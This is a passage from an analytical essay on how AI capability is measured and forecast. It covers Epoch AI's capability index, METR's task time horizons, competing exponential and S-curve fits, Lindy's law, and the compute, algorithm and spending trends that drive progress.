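The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which first described the method, put the zero at the difficulty of one easy benchmark. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, which would make GPT-5 66% more capable. On the current scale they score 126 and 150, a difference of 19%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on an arbitrary zero.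 Similarly, a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain in ECI score should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the size of these gains comes from the link function σ, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + (1/α) · ln(score/(1 − score)), so the link function determines how much capability each extra percentage point on a benchmark represents.

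Suppose we test four models, released a year apart, on a single benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The last row uses a linear link, in which capability rises in proportion to the score, and we chose its units so that the first step equals 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Capability, logistic link | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Capability, linear link | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |

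The same four scores show steady progress under one link function and slowing progress under the other. IQ has a similar problem. Psychologists rank people by their test results and then assign numbers that make the population follow a bell curve. That choice makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has found that the two steps represent equal amounts of intelligence.

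The data are not enough to determine which link to use. Ho and colleagues tried both a logistic link and a linear one cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained about 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, respectively. The choice matters less with dozens of benchmarks than with one, because most models score in the middle range of some benchmark, where the two links are nearly the same. Lewis accepts that a different link would change the details of the ECI chart more than its overall trend.

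He thinks a more serious assumption is that the link has the same shape for every benchmark. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the scores would determine only the order of the models. The method also reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests how well models can tell where a photograph was taken.

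### One trend on two charts

METR's formula for a model's chance of success has the same form as Epoch AI's, which uses the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. METR replaces capability with the logarithm of the model's horizon, and difficulty with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. If the logarithm of the horizon rises steadily, the horizon itself grows exponentially. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

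The two measures also agree closely in practice. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among models held back from the fit. Their conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's measurements. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's own version of the index and found an even tighter relationship, above 99%.

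When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose this holds exactly for the 80% horizon, and the best model starts with an ECI of 130 and an 80% horizon of 5 minutes. If the ECI then rises by a steady 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |
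| 80% horizon | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 5.3 hours | 43 hours |

Both rows describe the same models, but the ECI in the first row rises linearly while the horizon in the second grows eightfold every year. In the third year the ECI gains 15 points, the same as in the first, while the horizon gains 37 hours, compared with 35 minutes in the first. The 50% horizon would grow at the same rate as long as the success curve keeps its slope.

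Actual progress has been close to this example. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which at 5 points per doubling would make the horizon grow sevenfold a year. Even METR's results look nearly linear when plotted as the share of tasks solved. Lewis calculates that each 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

### Whether twice the task length means twice the capability

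Time has a true zero, so the time horizon is a ratio scale for task length. Lewis objects that capability is probably not proportional to task length. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the 50% horizon of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a larger advance than all progress in computing up to and including Claude Opus 4.5. Measured by the 80% horizon, it would have been about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But in any quantity that grows exponentially, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined.

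Measures also differ on which past advances were large. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the second step was almost twice as large as the first, although they warn that data on the earlier models are sparse. Lewis finds that the second step was about 30 times as large as the first when measured in minutes of task length.

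Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how people work. The time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in a model's ability produce exponential gains in the length of task it can complete. One reason to expect this is that complex tasks break down into simpler ones. If a task at each level of complexity consists of four tasks from the level below, successive levels might take 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. A model that moved up one level a year would quadruple its horizon every year. Differences between people also support this idea, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers over the same repairs, but few would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable.

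On this account, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability than the horizon itself, and progress has been roughly linear. As Lewis acknowledges, the data cannot confirm this, because they fit either description. The logarithm is not a reliable interval scale either, because difficulty for models rises unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect even the roughly straight overall relationship to continue for tasks longer than the 30 hours METR's collection covers.

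### Infinite time horizons

Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to complete every task that human experts can, with at least 80% success, would have an infinite 80% time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

This follows from the definition of the horizon and doesn't require the underlying research to speed up. The same system would have a finite ECI, because Epoch AI's formula gives a finite capability for any score below 100%, and Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9%. So the rule that 5 ECI points equal one doubling would have to fail first.

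We also can't tell from the argument when the curve will bend. In the comments on *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, one of the study's authors explained that they gave the point only a paragraph because any forecast from it would depend heavily on prior assumptions. For example, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, examines a forecasting model with a parameter d for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Changing d from 0.92 to 1, the value for ordinary exponential growth, moved the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

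Small changes in d have a large effect. If one doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 92% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.92) = 50 months. At 85% they fit into 27 months, and at 100% no finite time is enough. The fact that the curve must bend eventually is therefore only weak evidence that it will bend soon.

### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* projects AI capability in 2030 and claims that AI will by then be 200 times more capable than GPT-5. Both claims need a ratio scale of capability. The supplement shows that the numbers are METR's 80% time horizons divided by GPT-4's, with a trend line fitted to ten OpenAI models. The paper treats task length as "task difficulty", and then treats difficulty as capability. This assumes that a task twice as long is twice as difficult, and that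 a model able to do tasks twice as difficult is twice as capable.

Together the two projections imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. The same paper reports that GPT-5 scored 57% on a test framework covering ten cognitive domains, about twice GPT-4's 27%. If the ECI's current trend continued to the end of 2030, the score would be about 1.8 times GPT-4's, but that ratio is equally meaningless because the ECI's zero is arbitrary.

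The projection makes sense as a claim about task length. If GPT-4's 80% horizon was a sixth to a quarter of its 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, then 5,000 times the 80% horizon is about 50 to 70 hours. By this projection, AI models in 2030 will complete software tasks that take a person one to two working weeks, with an 80% success rate. The forecast is testable, and it may be too cautious, since horizons have recently doubled faster than the seven months it assumes.

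### Claims that do not depend on the scale

One reply to Lewis is that human working time is worth measuring whether or not it equals capability. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace, and employers pay for labour by the hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. The claim that the time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every few months is therefore definite, and the evidence supports it. The reply does not support the broader claim about capability, because horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a model that can do eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work.

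Lewis thinks economic measures such as revenue are the least bad, because they track something people care about. Money also has a true zero. But a trend on a meaningful scale may still not last. One reader pointed out in a reply that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Forecasting when models will reach a milestone requires even less, because an ordering is enough to say whether a model has reached a given level. In the worked example, the best model reaches an ECI of 175 and a horizon of 43 hours on the same day, whichever chart the forecaster uses. The choice of axis still affects the forecast. Extending a straight line through the horizons of 40 minutes in year 1 and 5.3 hours in year 2 gives only 10 hours in year 3, while doing the same on a logarithmic axis gives the correct 43. Forecasters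 can choose an axis by checking which has given better predictions for later models, without deciding which one measures capability. They need a separate argument that the milestone matters, for instance that a model with a one-month horizon could replace an employee.

If the speed of progress doubles abruptly, it doubles on every smooth scale. Converting to a new scale multiplies the speed by a factor that depends on the level of capability, and that level is almost the same just before and just after the change, so the factor cancels out. A gradual speed-up can appear on one scale and not on another, because the models being compared are at different levels and the factor does not cancel out. In the worked example, a steady 15 points a year looks like acceleration when plotted in hours.

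| Claim | New unit | New zero | Any smooth, order-preserving change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a given level by a given date | survives | survives | survives |
| One developer reaches a level six months after another | survives | survives | survives |
| Progress abruptly doubled in speed on a given date | survives | survives | survives |
| Progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023 | survives | survives | may fail |
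| Capability doubles every six months | survives | fails | may fail |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on the logarithm of METR's horizon in October 2024. Lewis suspects that each scale has its own kink, which no smooth conversion would remove. METR's collection combines very short exercises with longer tasks that may separate models more sharply, and the ECI benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks also test reasoning, which developers were training their models to do at the time. Steady progress could therefore look like a sudden acceleration on both charts, although Lewis calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

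## Exponential, S-shaped or faster: what the data can distinguish

The length of the software tasks AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, whether or not task length measures capability. But an S-curve looks exponential at first, and so do some curves that later grow faster than any exponential. The same measurements have therefore produced very different forecasts. In some, progress stops before models can do month-long tasks, while in others, by the end of 2029, models complete tasks that would take a person more than a century.

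### Why early data cannot reveal a distant ceiling

Let A be the S-curve, K its ceiling and E the exponential that it follows at the start. The logistic formula then becomes A = E / (1 + E/K), which rearranges to

(E − A) / E = A / K

An S-curve therefore falls below its early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below. The percentage growth rate drops by the same fraction, which lengthens the doubling time. The table shows the effect on a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

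| Share of the ceiling reached | Delay behind the exponential | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 19 days | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 7 weeks | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 40 months |

A gap of 10% is far too small to detect in METR's data. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Suppose a forecaster knows the early exponential trend exactly, and the trend predicts a horizon of 12 hours for a new model. If the model falls 72 minutes short, the implied ceiling is 108 hours. If it falls 7 minutes short, the implied ceiling is about 1,200 hours, and if it slightly exceeds the prediction, there is no sign of a ceiling. METR cites this sensitivity and the lack of any visible slowdown as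 reasons for not fitting a logistic curve.

A plateau can also be close in time without showing in the data. The ratio A/(K − A) keeps doubling at the original pace, so a curve at 10% of its ceiling reaches 50% after 3.2 of these doublings, or about 13 months at four months each. A forecaster who sees no slowdown can rule out a ceiling just above the current level, but not one ten times that level.

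Acceleration is equally hard to see early on. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, after a year the quantity is only about 13% higher than it would be with a constant four-month doubling time.

The average growth rate is much easier to establish than a bend in the curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. Counting the human testers' failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check with the public data.

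### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve and concluded that its inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and his co-authors fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

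That date implies a low ceiling, because an S-curve is halfway up at its inflection point. According to figures tdo relayed, the best measured horizon was 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve passing between them would reach about 100 minutes in June and level off at about 200.

The same paper proposes a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

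horizon = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B and R each follow an S-curve over time, R counts only for models trained to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. On this account, base ability grew quickly while developers scaled up data and model size, its growth slowed when further scaling became too expensive, and gains from reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

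Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the 15 models. These errors are in squared minutes, and their square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
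| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The sigmoid's small error is weak evidence for a plateau, because the curves were compared on squared error in minutes, which only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts equally for every model. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon gives a squared error of 188, while a 10% miss on a four-minute horizon, about GPT-4's level, gives 0.16. Even a tenfold miss on the four-minute horizon, putting it at 24 seconds, gives only 13. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and over the year or so that separates them, the middle of an S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line or a short piece of an exponential.

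Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting raw minutes. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so the uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. Fitting raw minutes assumes that METR measured a new model's horizon to within the same few minutes as an old model's.

The table also suggests that the fitting method matters more than the shape. Setting γ₂ to zero removes the reasoning term from the model with two exponentials and leaves METR's single exponential. The larger model therefore could not have done worse if both fits had minimised the same error, but its error is eight times as large.

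Ge and his co-authors concede much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits use different measures of error, and they note that their own models have more parameters and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also say that the multiplication of base and reasoning ability needs validation, and that the data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

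### How later models compare

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. It implied a ceiling of 200 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same original tasks. METR had added that model to its chart on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the 15-model dataset ended just before it. The measurement was too uncertain to settle the matter alone. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 12 hours, twice Lee's estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. Recent models score higher on METR's newer tasks than on the original ones, but raising the ceiling by the 55% that GPT-5 gained would bring it only to about five hours, the very bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the 16-hour limit of what the tasks could measure.

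The base-and-reasoning model is harder to test, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending METR's original 207-day doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours on that date. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached this level by February, even after allowing for the newer tasks. Both projections were therefore too low before they diverged, which is evidence against the slow exponential as well as the S-curves.

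After July, the two projections differ more. In the fitted model, reasoning was halfway to its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability was already levelling off, which leaves room for little more than one more doubling, to about 14 hours on the original tasks or about 21 on the newer ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, so it contains no model from that period. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November fill part of the gap, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on them.

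Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, converted scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI into task lengths and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. His chart appears in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026 which argues that such figures greatly overstate what models can do in real work. The estimate exceeds the 21 hours, but it assumes that the link between the index and task length still holds beyond the range where METR measured it. The results since July are therefore evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though weaker than the earlier evidence against the single sigmoid.

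There is also evidence against the claim that base ability has levelled off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes (the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone). The same researchers, using models up to April 2026, had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes only by 2028. An S-curve that was halfway up in November 2024 could at most double afterwards, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably well over double Redwood Research's estimate of about three minutes for the best earlier models. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausted the test's hardest tasks, and because training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without written steps.

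### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data, so a fairer test is how well it predicts the results of later models. Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earliest models and scored each curve's predictions for the following six months. They then added the next observation and fitted the curves again, repeating this until the end of the data.

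The candidate curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They describe the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows double-exponentially.

On the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, rather than a single straight line. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line predicted best on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code. Developers' recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such restricted conditions. The broad findings held when Epoch AI changed how it selected models, for example by using only the main numbered releases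 of three companies.

Two straight lines describe one exponential followed by a faster one, so the doubling time shortens once and then stays constant. If progress follows a smoothly accelerating curve instead, the doubling time will keep shortening. Several such curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI therefore found strong evidence of a speed-up but could not determine a precise growth rate, and the evidence does not show whether the speed-up was a single event.

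Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, and none of its eight curves had a ceiling. However, the broken lines could have bent downwards if growth had slowed, and on three of the measures growth sped up instead. The test therefore provides evidence against a slowdown that had begun by April, but little evidence for or against a later ceiling.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. It compared four paths that ability could follow over time, including one with a ceiling. All four described METR's version 1.1 results about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. The brackets give 95% intervals for when models reach a 50% horizon.

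| Path of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential in hours) | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

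The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. A fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date, showed most clearly how little the data constrain forecasts. The author started with a range of plausible dates, and fitting the curve to all of METR's results barely changed that range.

A member of METR's team replied in the comments that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. The author added the older models and found that the four paths still fitted about equally well, although none reproduced a visible kink in the trend around 2024. A line with a break might have done so, but the author did not try one. The power-law results give some evidence against a gradual slowdown, since that curve could have bent either way and the best fit accelerated.

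The reanalysis scored each curve by how well it predicted individual results left out of the fit, most of which lie between other known results. Epoch AI's procedure is closer to forecasting and can distinguish curves that fit past results similarly well. But it could not identify which accelerating curve was best, and its longest forecasts covered only a year.

The shape also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary from November 2026, notes that the public Anthropic models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. When unreleased models are added, the rate appears to have risen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, which had access to the unreleased models, estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times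 as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the usual conversion holds, the horizon's doubling time would have roughly halved. This is evidence for growth faster than the earlier exponential, but one year of data since the rate changed is too little to show whether it will keep rising.

### Successive S-curves

Exponential growth can outlast any single training method if developers keep introducing new ones. Suppose each method multiplies the time horizon by 8 over two years. Its contribution grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Developers introduce method A at the start, B after one year and C after two.

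| Month | A | B | C | Horizon (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | | | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1 | | 2.8 |
| 18 | 5.7 | 1.4 | | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | 23 |
| 30 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 64 |
| 36 | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 181 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | 362 |
| 48 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 |

From month 12 to month 36, the horizon grows 64-fold, doubling every four months, even though every method in the table has a ceiling. Growth slows after month 36 because there is no fourth method yet. An observer could not have foreseen this from the total alone, but someone who tracked the methods separately would have known that A and B had reached their ceilings.

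The growth rate in this example depends on how much each method contributes and how often new ones arrive. If each method still multiplied the horizon by 8 but new methods arrived two years apart, the average doubling time would be eight months instead of four. Progress would also look less even, with a pause around each switch to a new method.

Ge and colleagues prove a related theorem about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. While all the curves are in their early phase, their growth rates add up and the product grows exponentially. Each time one levels off, the product loses part of its growth rate, and after the last inflection point it stops growing. The product's growth can only slow down because all the components are growing from the outset, whereas in the table later methods replace the growth that earlier ones have lost. Ge and colleagues therefore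 conclude that continued exponential growth requires new breakthroughs, which they do not try to predict.

Reasoning models fit the pattern of a new wave, since their arrival in 2024 brought both a jump and a faster trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts a slower pace for 2026 or 2027, but growth would still be exponential. After the initial surge, it could settle back to about threefold a year, which means doubling every seven and a half months.

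The airspeed record rose through such a sequence and then stopped. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and a better one then replaced all but the last, which reached about 3,500 km/h. That record still stands because nobody has had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor.

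### "All exponentials become sigmoids"

Sceptics often respond to charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander accepts that no process can grow forever, but objects that this doesn't tell us when growth will stop, because it would be true whether progress levelled off at 100-hour tasks or at 100-year tasks.

Alexander's essay collects forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates in various countries to level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that annual additions of solar power would stop rising, but they continued to grow. He ranks the Wharton School team's S-curve for METR's data first among these forecasts, because the next model released after the analysis scored far above the curve.

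These cases show that a trend can continue long after experts expect it to level off, but Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed. They cannot show how often trends level off when predicted, and someone could compile a similar list of trends that forecasters extended too far. Even among his examples, the decline in South Korea's birth rate may have ended recently, and the airspeed record did level off.

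Alexander proposes applying Lindy's law to processes that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is extremely unlikely to erupt within the next hour, but one that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to.

The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the process's life. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least x more is then

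P = T / (T + x)

When x equals T, the chance is 50%, so the median remaining life equals the time already elapsed. For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%. Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling to 2019, so by 2026 the trend had lasted seven years and its median remaining life is also seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

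The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's results suggest that the trend in AI changed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Counting from two years ago instead of seven raises the chance of a change within two years from 22% to 50%. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the next one could be another acceleration.

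The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking in 2026 how long AI progress will last because growth has become dramatic and expensive, and trends may be closer to their limits at such times than at a random moment. The formula also applies only if the observer knows nothing else about the process, but forecasters know a good deal about how AI developers produce each new generation of models.

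Alexander agrees that such knowledge is better than Lindy's law where it exists. An epidemiologist can forecast the peak of an epidemic from how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it, well before growth in cases starts to slow. For AI, comparable quantities include the planned growth in data centres and how fast researchers improve algorithms. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain either which of these will run out and when, or why Lindy's law should not be the default.

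## What drives the growth and how long the drivers can last

AI developers put far more into each generation of models than into the last: more computing power (compute), better algorithms, more training data and more money. Growth in capability depends on these inputs continuing to grow, or on new methods that make better use of them. According to forecasts, developers will reach the main limits on compute and text data between 2026 and the early 2030s.

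### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how much a model improves when its developers use more compute. In the simplest form, error falls as a power of compute:

error = a · C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, whatever the starting level. That is about ten times as much if b is 0.3, and about a million times if b is 0.05. *From AGI to ASI* describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, although simple versions sometimes break down.

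These diminishing returns are compatible with exponential growth in task length. If one failed step ruins a task and a model fails each step with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 50% at about n = 0.69/p. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* found that this kind of statistical model fits METR's results reasonably well. In the table, b is 0.3 and effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold a year.

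| Year | Effective compute | Chance of failing a step | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4% | 17 |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 69 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 138 |

The first tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by four percentage points, and the fourth cuts it by only half a point. But halving the failure rate doubles the length of the chain, whether the rate started at 8% or 1%. Task length therefore grows exponentially as long as compute does. If effective compute instead rose by 10,000 units a year after year 4, the next doubling of task length would take nine years and the one after that 90.

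Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether time horizons actually follow a power law of this kind. They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms but differ in compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each family and benchmark. Horizons levelled off slightly for the largest models. This may be partly because some families train models of every size on the same amount of data, and correcting for it raised the variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider two families decisive.

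Their figures also suggest that each doubling of task length takes about four times as much effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, and the estimated gain from better algorithms, about 3.5-fold a year, was similar. If all three grow 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and the horizon grows as its square root.

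### Training compute and the money behind it

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Larger computer systems account for most of this growth. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026 and finds a 160-fold increase in raw speed, or about 3.55-fold a year. Training runs are also getting longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying the two rates gives almost exactly fivefold.

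Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in system size, since chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

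Sales help pay for the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the compute to train their successors. Growth in compute therefore depends partly on whether customers keep finding the models useful.

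### Better algorithms and falling prices

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a model can reach the same performance with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* collects estimates of threefold to sixfold improvement a year, largely from many small changes. It multiplies a conservative threefold by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for larger investment, then rounds the result, about 11, down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

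Better algorithms may themselves depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. When β is above zero, each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments and for training grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The equation leaves out researchers' labour, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up research without more chips.

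Prices have fallen faster than these efficiency estimates would imply. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the estimate follows the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks, and counts all the text the model generates along the way. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75%, adjusted for guessing, on a doctoral-level science test for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025.

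Costs fall fastest for the newest capabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs drop 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate compounds to a 75-fold fall and the second to a fivefold fall. A company that reaches a new level first may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up.

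Only part of the 13-fold fall therefore comes from better algorithms. If hardware contributes 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold, the remaining factor of about three would come from price competition, cheaper ways of running models and training aimed at the benchmarks. The fall also applies to capabilities that already exist, while the cost of training a new frontier model is still rising.

### Compute spent on each answer

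Because reasoning models use more compute on each question, longer time horizons might come mainly from spending more on each attempt. If so, growth would lose its economic value once a model cost as much as the worker it replaced.

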